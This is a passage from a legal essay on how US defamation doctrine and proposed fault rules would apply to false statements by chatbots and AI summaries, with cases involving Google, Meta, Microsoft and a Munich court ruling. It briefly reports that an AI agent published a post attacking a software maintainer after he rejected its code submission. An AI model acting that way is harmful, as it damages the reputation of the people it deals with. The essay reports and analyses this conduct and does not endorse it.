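The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). After a Chicago policeman shot and killed a young man, the victim's family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz to represent them in a civil suit. American Opinion, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, then accused Gertz of arranging the officer's murder conviction as part of a communist campaign against the police. It also called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. These claims were false, and the managing editor had not checked them. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge set the award aside because the article dealt with a matter of public interest. The appeals court upheld that decision because the editor knew nothing about Gertz beyond what he had read in the article, and so had not doubted its truth.

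The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Lewis Powell held that the actual malice rule depends on who the victim is, not on whether the subject interests the public. Some people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures in every context. Others step into a particular controversy to influence its outcome, and the rule covers only statements connected with that controversy. Powell thought someone might also become a public figure without doing anything purposeful, but that such cases were "exceedingly rare". Gertz had published books and served on civic committees, but he was a private figure because none of the prospective jurors had heard of him and he had never discussed the officer's case with the press.

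Powell justified the distinction partly by access to the media. Officials and celebrities can usually get a reply into print or on the air, and private people usually can't, so a false statement does private people more damage. He put more weight on choice, reasoning that people who run for office or seek prominence accept closer scrutiny and a greater risk of false statements about them, while private people have not accepted that risk and so deserve compensation more.

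He admitted that neither generalisation would hold in every case. He wrote that the Court had to lay down broad rules because weighing the interests afresh in each lawsuit would make the results unpredictable. A developer can rely on that admission, because both generalisations fit AI output badly.

### Replying to an answer nobody showed you

A newspaper's readers all see the same sentence, and a senator can answer it in the next edition. Suppose instead that users ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about her in a year, and one answer in 500 accuses her of taking a bribe. About 200 people read the accusation, each privately and in slightly different words. An aide who checks by asking 20 times has about a 4% chance of seeing it. If the senator finds out, she could hold a press conference, but that would tell millions of people about an accusation that had reached 200.

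Fame still helps the senator. Out of 200 readers, at least one is fairly likely to ask her office or a reporter about the bribe, which is more or less how Starbuck learned that Meta's chatbot had placed him at the Capitol. A doubtful reader can also check the claim in a minute because plenty of reliable text about a senator exists, while a reader who sees the same claim about a roofer may find nothing either way. If the chatbot searches the web, it may also find her denial and include it in later answers, a form of reply that newspaper readers never got.

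Powell noted that the truth "rarely catches up with a lie", and he treated the chance to reply as relevant without claiming that it was enough. On that view, the access argument still holds for AI summaries that a search engine shows to everyone who types the same query. The victim can see what other people see there, but the argument is much weaker for private chats.

### What a public figure has agreed to

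The argument from choice rests on the assumption that falsehoods about politicians come from people paying attention to them. A candidate can expect some mistakes of that kind, such as a blogger misreading a campaign-finance report. But when a chatbot invents a senator's guilty plea, the falsehood does not come from anyone scrutinising the senator.

The risk that a chatbot will make up something defamatory is a poor reason to give senators less protection than dentists, because that risk falls on everybody. A developer would answer that Powell wrote about risk as well as scrutiny. He said the media may assume that public figures have accepted an "increased risk of injury from defamatory falsehood", and anybody who runs for office now knows that chatbots sometimes make things up about politicians. But chatbots make things up about dentists too, perhaps more often.

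The actual malice rule applies to a limited-purpose public figure only in the controversy he joined. For a gun-rights broadcaster, it covers claims about the gun debate but not a malicious neighbour's story about his marriage. A language model is more likely to attach an accusation to a subject that already appears alongside his name. ChatGPT linked Mark Walters to a gun-rights foundation and Mark Lemley to trade secrets. Many of a model's false accusations will therefore concern the controversy that made the victim a public figure, where the law protects him least.

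The pattern has exceptions. Google's models generated text accusing Starbuck of raping a minor, an accusation unrelated to his campaign against corporate diversity programmes. If he is only a limited-purpose public figure, he could argue that he is a private figure for the sexual accusations.

### Fame that came from the falsehood

Scott Shambaugh is now fairly well known, at least among programmers, mostly because an AI agent attacked him. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether that kind of fame makes someone a public figure. Ronald Hutchinson studied aggression in animals, such as jaw clenching under stress, and NASA and the Navy thought his work might help them keep crews calm in cramped quarters. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave the agencies that had funded the research his "Golden Fleece" award for wasting public money. He publicized the award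 in a press release and a newsletter that reached about 100,000 people. Hutchinson sued, and the lower courts held that he was a public figure because he had sought federal grants and newspapers had printed his response to the award.

The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people accused of defamation cannot "create their own defense by making the claimant a public figure". Before the award, Hutchinson's publications had reached only a small group of specialists, like those of most researchers. He gained access to reporters afterwards, and only to answer Proxmire. He lacked the "regular and continuing access to the media" that Burger expected of a public figure.

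Shambaugh looks much like Hutchinson. He helped maintain a widely used charting library and was known mainly to people who used or contributed to it. The operator of MJ Rathbun can't use the news coverage of the post, or Shambaugh's popular reply, to prove that he was a public figure when the agent published it. The operator's best argument would be that a public controversy about AI-written code already existed and that Shambaugh joined it by rejecting the agent's submission on GitHub, where anybody could read his reasons. That argument seems weak, because he was applying the project's policy to one submission and nothing suggests that he was trying to sway a wider debate.

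If Shambaugh is a private figure, the operator's failure to review the post could be enough to prove fault, whatever the operator suspected.

He may have a weaker claim if an AI system invents something else about him, because he has since written at length, for a large audience, about the dangers of autonomous agents. *Hutchinson* protects him as long as he was only answering the attack. But a court could find that a victim who starts campaigning has entered the controversy by choice, and the victim would then have to prove actual malice if a chatbot misstated their part in it. Warning others may therefore weaken a victim's later claims.

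James Keene was already famous before the statements he is suing over. He describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series "Black Bird" dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI summaries said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. The description seems to fit the prisoner he was sent to inform on. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of the suit proceed. Keene amended his complaint on October 14 to allege that Google kept publishing false claims through late September, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

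Google could argue that Keene is a public figure, at least on the subject of his time in prison. Keene has a useful precedent in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who commits a crime does not automatically become a public figure, even for comments about the conviction. But Ilya Wolston had only failed to appear before a grand jury and wanted no attention, whereas Keene is an author and television producer. Google's summary allegedly described Keene's name as referring to "a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". That description has no legal weight, though his lawyers would presumably quote it if Google called him famous.

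### One accusation, four plaintiffs

The plaintiff's status as a public or private figure determines what level of fault they must prove. Two later court decisions established who must prove whether the statement is true and what the plaintiff can recover.

In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a plaintiff suing over a newspaper's report on a matter of public concern must prove that the defamatory statement is false, even if he is a private figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that a chain of beer shops had links to organised crime. Pennsylvania had followed the common-law presumption that a defamatory statement is false until the publisher proves otherwise. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that some false statements would go unpunished because nobody could disprove them, but she preferred that to deterring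 true ones.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that requiring plaintiffs to prove falsity gave a "character assassin" a licence to spread gossip that nobody could check. Most plaintiffs suing over AI statements will not have this problem, because a search of court records can disprove an invented lawsuit or guilty plea. Invented witnesses are harder to disprove. Starbuck, for example, has to show that the nanny in one story never existed.

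The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985) dealt with damages. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting agency, told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistakenly attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the firm. The agency sent a correction but would not tell the builder which subscribers had received the report. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

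Under *Gertz*, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, which includes humiliation and damage to reputation as well as lost money. Presumed and punitive damages require actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, the Court limited that requirement to speech on matters of public concern and upheld the builder's entire award. Powell, writing for three justices, explained that the credit report concerned no public issue, served only the credit agency and its customers, and went to five subscribers who had agreed to keep it confidential.

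Suppose a chatbot falsely says that someone kept $40,000 donated to a gun-rights charity. It says this to a voter about a senator, to a listener about a gun-rights broadcaster, to a recruiter about a volunteer software maintainer, and to a wholesaler about a local hardware shop that wants to buy on credit.

| Plaintiff | Fault to prove | Standard of proof for fault | Who proves truth or falsity | Damages open |
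|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | Actual malice | Clear and convincing | The senator | Actual, presumed and punitive |
| Broadcaster | Actual malice | Clear and convincing | The broadcaster | Actual, presumed and punitive |
| Maintainer | Usually negligence | More likely than not | The maintainer | Actual injury; the rest only with actual malice |
| Hardware shop | Usually negligence | More likely than not | Depends on state law if the matter is purely private | Possibly all three without actual malice |

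The broadcaster's row depends on which charity is involved. If it were a children's hospital, he might be a private figure for this accusation and move down a row. The senator would stay in the same row, because theft bears on her fitness for office.

The senator and the broadcaster can claim every kind of damages, but only because they have already proved actual malice. The maintainer has less to prove, but his award will be smaller. He can recover for the lost job if the recruiter testifies that he lost it because of the answer. If the recruiter ignored the answer, a lawsuit may not be worth the expense.

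The shop's position is the least certain. The wholesaler's question is much like a credit check, and the chatbot's answer shares most of the features Powell listed. It went to one reader, it served a commercial purpose, and the developer already has a business reason to be accurate. The developer would reply that stealing from donors is a matter of public concern whoever asks about it, and that the wholesaler, unlike the agency's subscribers, is free to pass the answer on. Judge Cason sided with the developer on a similar argument in the Walters case, but the statement there concerned a lawsuit on the public record.

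In *Gertz*, Powell approved the negligence standard for statements that a careful editor would recognize as dangerous to someone's reputation. He left open whether it also covers errors that look harmless, a question that now looks relevant to AI. No editor reads a chatbot's answer, but a developer can program a filter to do much the same job by looking for words such as "embezzled" next to a name. That filter would miss the danger in a false statement that a kosher butcher sells pork.

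The Supreme Court has also not decided whether the Constitution protects non-media defendants as fully as media defendants, a question it expressly left open in *Hutchinson* and *Hepps*. Most lower courts now treat individuals and newspapers alike, and Judge Cason applied the actual malice rule to OpenAI.

*Gertz* sets a minimum, and some states demand more from private plaintiffs. Colorado and Indiana require them to prove actual malice when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, which is roughly the rule that Powell declined to impose nationwide. Since 2020, a New York statute has required the same for public statements, and for other exercises of free speech, on any subject that is not purely private. A New York maintainer accused of robbing a charity would probably have to prove actual malice, as the senator would, but without a press office to answer the accusation. It is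 unclear whether the statute covers an AI system's answer in a private chat, a situation its drafters are unlikely to have considered.

### Wolf River Electric

The clearest example of a private plaintiff is Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer. Google's AI summaries linked it to a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, though no government had ever sued it. According to PPC Land, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled the suit. Wolf River sued in Ramsey County in March 2025.

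The false statement about Walters had one reader, who did not believe it, and Walters claimed no harm. Wolf River has customers who believed what Google said and acted on it. Eugene Volokh's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract on March 5, 2025, even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured them that the story was false. Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because of such losses and because the company appears not to be a public figure.

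The amounts Wolf River claims are harder to accept. In a letter served with its complaint, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at between about $110 million and $210 million. At $150,000 each, it would take about 165 lost contracts to reach even the $24.7 million, and more if a court counts only lost profit. The company also said it was entitled to presumed damages. A government lawsuit over sales practices is almost certainly a matter of public concern, so *Gertz* would bar presumed damages unless Wolf River proves actual malice. Minnesota's highest court took the same view of presumed damages in 2019. Even under an easier standard of fault, then, the company must still trace its losses customer by customer.

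Google tried to move the case to federal court in June 2025. Large companies generally prefer federal judges, who have a reputation for dismissing more cases and being less sympathetic to the local side. Google had thirty days to ask once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake, which it learned from the $24.7 million letter on March 14. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline by nearly two months. No state ruling on the merits appears to have followed. A jury there may become the first to decide whether an AI company was negligent in publishing a hallucination.

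### Evidence that the company holds

Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about a convicted terrorist. Battle sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland in 2023, but the next year the judge sent the case to arbitration at Microsoft's request, before deciding the question of fault. Arbitration is private, so the public may never learn what Microsoft knew or how an arbitrator judged it. This could be common, because people defamed by chatbots are often customers of the companies that run them and have accepted their terms.

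Plaintiffs whose cases go forward still need the developer's records to prove fault, and the public-figure rule determines how many they need. A private plaintiff can gather some evidence of negligence without them, for example by having an expert test the defendant's model against its rivals. But no outside test can show whether an engineer doubted a particular sentence, so the senator needs complaint records, the list of blocked claims, internal messages and sworn answers from the staff who wrote them.

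A public figure who must prove actual malice can ask what the defendant thought about the statement, because in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) the Supreme Court refused to let journalists keep their thoughts about a story secret from such a plaintiff. People who sue over a chatbot's statements have one advantage over people who sue newspapers. The Inquirer's reporters could lawfully refuse to name their sources, which made it harder for the beer-shop owner to show that the story was false or careless, whereas a chatbot has no confidential sources. A developer can object that its logs contain other people's private conversations, but in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chat logs with the users' identities removed.

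To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff must plead facts that make actual malice plausible, which is difficult while the company still holds those facts. In California and New York, a defendant can also file an early motion that generally halts discovery until the judge rules. Unlike a newspaper story, a chatbot's answer has no byline, named sources or earlier coverage to start from, so a plaintiff who has never written to the company may have nothing to plead except that its product makes mistakes.

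### Calls to overrule *Sullivan*

Some judges think public figures should not have to prove actual malice at all. Justice Byron White, who wrote *St. Amant* and joined *Sullivan*, came to agree. Concurring in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* in 1985, he wrote that the Court had struck "an improvident balance" in *Sullivan*. He argued that when an official cannot prove actual malice, the jury finds for the newspaper and the public may conclude that the story was true. False information about the government then stays in circulation, and a person's career may end over an error that reasonable checking would have caught. White thought the Constitution did not prevent courts from at least declaring a statement false.

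His complaint applies with some force to chatbots. If a senator lost her suit because nobody at the company had doubted the bribery story, a chatbot summarising the news could easily present her defeat as support for the story.

Others object on historical grounds. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal in his $300 million suit against CNN, without explanation, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas (2026) dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, and Gorsuch joined him. Thomas wrote that the founding generation believed public figures had, if anything, stronger claims for damages than other people, and that he would have taken the case to reconsider the rule. Declining an appeal does not mean the Court endorses the rule. It takes four justices to hear an appeal, and only these two said they wanted to hear this one.

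The dissent cited Judge Barbara Lagoa of the Eleventh Circuit, who had agreed that *Sullivan* required her to rule for CNN. She also wrote that the network had "simply lied" about Dershowitz, Law&Crime reports. Her colleagues thought the evidence showed that the commentators believed what they said, and the two readings seem incompatible.

Dershowitz's case against CNN would have been a poor one for deciding what should happen to AI companies. According to the National Constitution Center, CNN argued that it had aired the full video of his remarks and invited him on air more than once to clarify them. This is the kind of access Powell had in mind, and no chatbot offers its victims anything similar. CNN's commentators were also people who could testify about what they believed.

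If the Court overruled *Sullivan*, the consequences for developers would depend on which related rulings it also overruled. If it kept the minimum fault requirement from *Gertz*, a senator would have to prove negligence, as the maintainer does. But Thomas's historical argument supports a return to the older common law, which presumed falsity and harm and required no proof of carelessness. Under that law, a developer would owe damages even for a hallucination that no precaution could have prevented.

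### The case for keeping the rule for AI speech

People who ask a chatbot why a governor is under indictment want the answer for the same reasons as people who read about it in a newspaper. Brennan argued in both *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* and *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on whether its source is an individual, a union or a corporation. He was not thinking of software, but readers gain the same information whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. Powell accepted in *Gertz* that false statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves, but he still thought it necessary to "protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters".

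Fear of lawsuits might lead a chatbot's developer to avoid politics sooner than it would a newspaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns one cent from each answer about a politician, and that one such answer in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is then ten cents an answer, so the sensible business decision is to stop discussing politicians. A newspaper that stopped covering politics would lose its readers, but a chatbot that declined to discuss a senator's finances would lose very few users, because they would still need it for recipes and spreadsheets. Accurate answers about corruption would disappear first, because a filter would be most likely to flag them as libel.

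The plaintiffs in these cases would include some of the most powerful people in the country. Under a negligence rule, a governor could sue a company whose chatbot describes his record to millions of voters, much as Sullivan sued the Times, and offer to drop the suit if the company changed the answers. In a milder example, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI when the company settled with him. Meta may have wanted his advice, but a president with a credible lawsuit could pressure a company into changes it didn't want.

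A separate rule for machine-written text would also be awkward to apply. Reporters now draft with AI tools and then revise. If the machine's sentences had less protection than the reporter's, a court would have to work out who wrote each clause before deciding what level of fault to require. Powell chose broad categories of plaintiff to keep judges out of that kind of inquiry.

Critics can reply that developers sell answers, and that in the builder's case Powell thought speech of that kind was "hardy" enough to survive some liability. Brennan was also protecting citizens who believed their criticism was true, whereas nobody believed the sentence about the senator's bribe. The reply is strongest where a developer could have stopped the false accusation without suppressing true ones, for example by checking that a cited page contains the claim. As such checks improve, a stricter rule would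 suppress fewer true statements, and the self-censorship argument will weaken.

The burden on public figures is also lighter than it first appears, because a senator who has notified the company of the bribery story has a much better claim over any repetition. She cannot recover for the harm done by the first 200 answers. Under *Sullivan*, an official cannot recover for a newspaper's honest mistake either, but the official can read the newspaper's story, while the senator may never see the AI's answers.

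## Would a different rule of fault work better?

Mark Walters would have lost even under a rule of fault more favorable to plaintiffs, because Judge Cason found that a reader in Frederick Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's story as fact, and Walters said he had suffered no harm. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is a better test of the alternatives, because Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true and the dispute is mostly about what its staff knew. Scholars have proposed several rules under which the staff's knowledge would matter less, or not at all.

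| Rule | What the plaintiff would prove | Who would pay | Walters | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A practical change to the system would have prevented the statement | The developer, if the change was worth making | Loses; he called no expert | Good chance where a cited page did not support the claim |
| Objective standard of care | The developer, operator or user took less care than a reasonable person would | Whoever was careless | Loses, as he did on negligence | Probably reaches a jury |
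| Protection for prompt correction | He told the company, and it did not act | Only a company that ignored him; earlier losses stay with the victim | Loses; he never asked for a correction | Depends on what his letters said and what Google did next |
| Strict liability | Somebody read a false and damaging statement about him | The developer, however careful | Loses on meaning and harm | Wins on every statement that had a reader |

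The results for Starbuck assume that he can name people who read the statements, because all of these rules still require a reader.

### Treating the chatbot as a product

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, the media law scholar Nina Brown proposes applying product liability law to chatbots, because a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective doesn't have to show what the designer was thinking. No human directly chooses a chatbot's words, so state of mind is hard to determine for either the program or its developer. Brown suggests using product law either as a separate claim or as a way of deciding fault within a libel suit.

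Under the usual American test for design defects, a plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, the kind of feasible change that the New York University clinic thought Walters should have to name. For Starbuck, an obvious candidate is a program that opens each cited page and checks that it mentions him. For Walters, the change would have been a rule that ChatGPT must not summarise a link it cannot open.

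The jury then weighs the cost of the change against the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking links costs a tenth of a cent per answer and would prevent 500 false accusations a year, each causing $2,000 of harm. If the developer has to check only the 100 million answers a year that accuse a named person of something, it would spend $100,000 to prevent $1 million of harm, and omitting the check looks careless. If it has to check all 10 billion of its answers, it would spend $10 million to prevent the same harm, and omitting the check looks sensible. A plaintiff's expert would therefore try hard to define the change narrowly.

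Eugene Volokh has proposed a narrower theory of negligent design for private figures. For example, a developer could have its program check quotations against its sources and remove any it can't find. The invented prosecution of R.R. included quotations like these. This check would remove very little true information, which is an advantage over blocking names or topics, but it would miss any accusation that the model makes in its own words.

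Brown's separate claim would rely on product law, which developed around physical injuries and which courts have been reluctant to extend to the contents of publications. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in a suit against the publisher by two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A developer would compare its chatbot to the encyclopedia. Under Brown's other suggestion, the plaintiff would sue for libel and use the design only as evidence of carelessness, and so would not have to win that argument.

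Both versions would also leave the jury in each lawsuit to judge engineering trade-offs from the testimony of rival experts, so two juries could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Judging conduct from the outside

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that tests of intention may let people escape liability by using a program that has no intentions. In their 2024 essay on AI programs as risky agents, they argue that using a program in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. They favour objective standards, under which a court can either ask whether the people who built or used the program took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, or attribute to them the intention that a person acting that way would ordinarily have.

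A rule based on whether the operator took reasonable steps works well for the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post, because its operator could have read the post with very little effort.

Attributing an intention is much harsher. A human who writes that a named nanny accused Starbuck of something, when no such nanny exists, has lied. If a court attributed that liar's state of mind to Google, nearly every invented accusation would count as actual malice, which would be close to strict liability. I think the reasonable-steps version is better, though it differs little from Volokh's theory except that it also covers operators and users.

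Neither version fits *St. Amant*, where the Court declined to judge a speaker by what a prudent publisher would have done. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the decision protects people who might otherwise keep their honest beliefs to themselves, and that a program has no beliefs. But the developer still decides which subjects the program may discuss, and could restrict them for fear of a lawsuit.

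### Protecting companies that correct their mistakes

When Walters sued, the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky raised the possibility of a gentler rule in Popular Science's *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims*. A statute could protect a company from liability for AI-generated defamation if the company took steps to correct false accusations as soon as it heard about them. Lidsky did not think disclaimers should protect developers, who warn that their systems are unreliable while promoting them as better and better. She also doubted that politicians would handle the question well.

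Lidsky's proposal resembles Volokh's notice theory but would mainly affect private plaintiffs. Under the notice theory, a complaint gives plaintiffs a chance to prove actual malice, and private plaintiffs can still sue over carelessness that came before it. Lidsky's proposal would remove that earlier claim. Wolf River Electric says customers were already cancelling contracts when its sales staff noticed something was wrong, so it would recover nothing for those contracts. A senator would lose much less, since she can seldom prove actual malice before a complaint anyway.

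This rule would mostly hurt private victims with real losses. A legislature might accept that in return for quick corrections, but it would first have to define what counts as a correction. The 22 statements about Starbuck contained many different claims, and a company could promptly fix each one he reported while its models produced another.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for every false and damaging statement that reached a reader, whatever precautions it had taken. Its customers would then share losses that, under a negligence rule, the victim bears if the developer was careful. If, for illustration, 1,000 people a year proved average losses of $20,000 against a company with 10 million subscribers, the cost would be $2 a year per subscriber.

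Strict liability also removes the incentive that the actual malice rule gives developers to stay ignorant of their models' errors. A developer that had to pay whether or not it knew of an error would have good reason to look for errors.

Under strict liability, a developer's cheapest precaution would often be to stop its model from answering, even more so than under a negligence rule. Even a model that was right about 99 convictions out of 100 might cost too much to leave running on that subject, and its users would lose the 99 correct answers.

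### Which of these rules the Constitution allows

For private figures, *Gertz* permits a negligence standard, so a state could already adopt design-based fault or the reasonable-steps standard. It could impose strict liability only for statements that concern no public issue, and perhaps not even then. Lidsky's protection raises no First Amendment problem, because the actual malice rule sets the minimum protection for speakers and a legislature can add more. Some state constitutions guarantee a remedy for injury to reputation, which might be an obstacle to a state statute but not to a federal one.

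I doubt that a public figure could avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a chatbot as a defective product. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court required a family to prove actual malice when they sued for invasion of privacy over a false magazine story. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), it required the same of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued for emotional distress over a crude parody. A senator who claimed that a chatbot's defective design had made it accuse her of taking a bribe would be seeking damages for the same injury, from the same words, as in a defamation suit. The First Amendment limits legislatures here as much as it limits courts.

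A remedy without damages might work better. In 1985 Charles Schumer, then a congressman, introduced a bill to let public figures ask a court to declare a media statement false, without proving anyone's state of mind and without receiving damages. Congress did not pass it. For a senator whose main complaint is that a chatbot keeps repeating a bribery story, a declaration followed by a correction would help considerably. *Sullivan* involved an official's suit for damages, and courts would still have to settle whether the First Amendment allows a declaration without proof of fault.

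### Is the output speech at all?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers. The leading American decision to question that is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbot characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had compared its product to video games and films without explaining why a language model's words are expressive.

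Conway drew on a 2024 opinion about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful is still making an expressive choice of its own. If no human choice lies behind the words, there may be no speaker to protect. Chatbots probably fall somewhere in between, because developers make many choices about what their models should and shouldn't write but don't choose the individual sentences.

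Judge Cason applied the actual malice rule to ChatGPT in the same week as Conway's decision and did not treat the question as difficult. In the Starbuck case, both sides assumed the rule applied, so the July 2026 decision did not test it.

Even if a chatbot is not a speaker, its readers may have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any. A developer could argue that its users are in the same position. That argument would be strong against a statute that stopped chatbots from discussing politicians, but it is weaker against liability for a made-up bribery accusation. Readers have no interest in receiving a false accusation, though they do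 have an interest in the true answers that a frightened developer might withhold. The argument against liability therefore depends on how many true answers a stricter rule would suppress.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have started to write liability rules for AI developers, though not specifically for libel. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Neither proposal is law.

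The person a chatbot defames is usually a third party with no contract with the developer, and a hallucination is clearly unintended. A court might therefore read the SAFE AI Act's language to cover false accusations unless Congress excluded them. But if the rule reached a senator's claim for damages, the developer would invoke *Sullivan* and probably win. Such a law could help Shambaugh, who is a private figure. If MJ Rathbun's post counted as a model's unintended action, Shambaugh would have a claim against a model company even if no employee had been careless. Section 230 might be another obstacle, depending on whether the final text addressed it.

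The European Union is having a similar debate. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation, but centrist allies of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to bring the rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The EU's newer product liability rules don't cover libel, because they apply to personal injury, property damage and lost data but not to reputation. European courts have handled AI libel claims without either set of rules.

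### Two publishers and a search for "scam"

In January 2026, Google suggested the search term "Betrugsmasche", meaning a scam, to people who typed in the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop. A search with that term on January 20 produced an AI overview that began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The overview described subscription traps and advised readers not to pay. Six days later, another search produced an overview with claims about bills for phone calls that never took place. Google's system had confused the publishing house and its subsidiary with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about one of those companies and didn't mention either publisher.

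The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. A search on February 10 produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled for the publishers on nearly everything. German law distinguishes a direct infringer, whose own conduct does the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to harm done by someone else. Earlier decisions had treated search engines as indirect infringers, liable only after a complaint about an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without them and they can't check every page they link to. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because only Google could influence the system that wrote the overview, and because the overview affirmed the user's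 query, organised the material in its own way, gave advice, and connected the publishers with companies that none of the linked pages connected them with.

They did not think the older protection could be extended to the overview. People can find websites through ordinary links, so search does not depend on AI summaries, and Google had not shown that liability would make such summaries impossible. Google could also check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. If the publishers could not sue Google, they would have no one to sue, because the cited websites had never made the accusation.

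Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich judges compared such users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself. The overview gave no hint that it might be wrong. Cason reached the opposite result in Georgia because she considered one experienced reader who had seen several warnings, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary person looking up a shop.

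Nobody had to establish what Google's staff had believed. The judges mentioned that the publishers had given notice anyway, which would have mattered under a rule like Lidsky's. For most of the damaging factual claims, Google had to prove truth, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The publishers had to disprove only the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the judges thought it too mild to shift the burden to Google. They failed to disprove it.

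Some of the statements counted as opinions, which German law protects more strongly. The judges took a position on the question that Conway left open, accepting that Google could rely on freedom of expression in principle. But they gave the opinions less weight because an algorithm's opinion is not anybody's conviction, offering the overview was mainly a commercial activity, and the opinions rested on false facts. An American court could not reduce the protection in this way in a senator's case, because once the actual malice rule applies, it applies in full.

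The judges in LG München I (2026) appear to have made a mistake. They refused to ban the claim that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way because, they said, neither overview contained it. But the official German text reproduces both overviews, and the first ends with almost exactly those words.

### An order instead of damages

The publishers received an injunction but no money. Google must stop making the banned statements or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and its managers could in theory go to prison. The order is not limited to Germany. Google had already changed the overview to warn users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The judges thought this was insufficient because the system might produce the old text again and Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if it did.

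In Germany, a person can usually get an injunction against a false statement without proving fault, but must prove at least negligence to get damages. The Munich ruling is therefore evidence about something like Schumer's proposal. It is much weaker evidence about strict liability for damages, because the publishers did not receive any.

Google said it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow," according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). In *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, The Decoder expects Google to cite a Berlin judgment of June 1, which treated AI overviews as another kind of search result. That trademark case concerned overviews that named cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The overviews largely repeated the ordinary search results, according to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026),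 and the law firm thinks the two rulings are compatible. I agree, because Google's system invented the publishers' connection with the shady companies but did not invent the perfumes.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems produce. He lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar results under different statutes. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationally.

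### Grok and Campact

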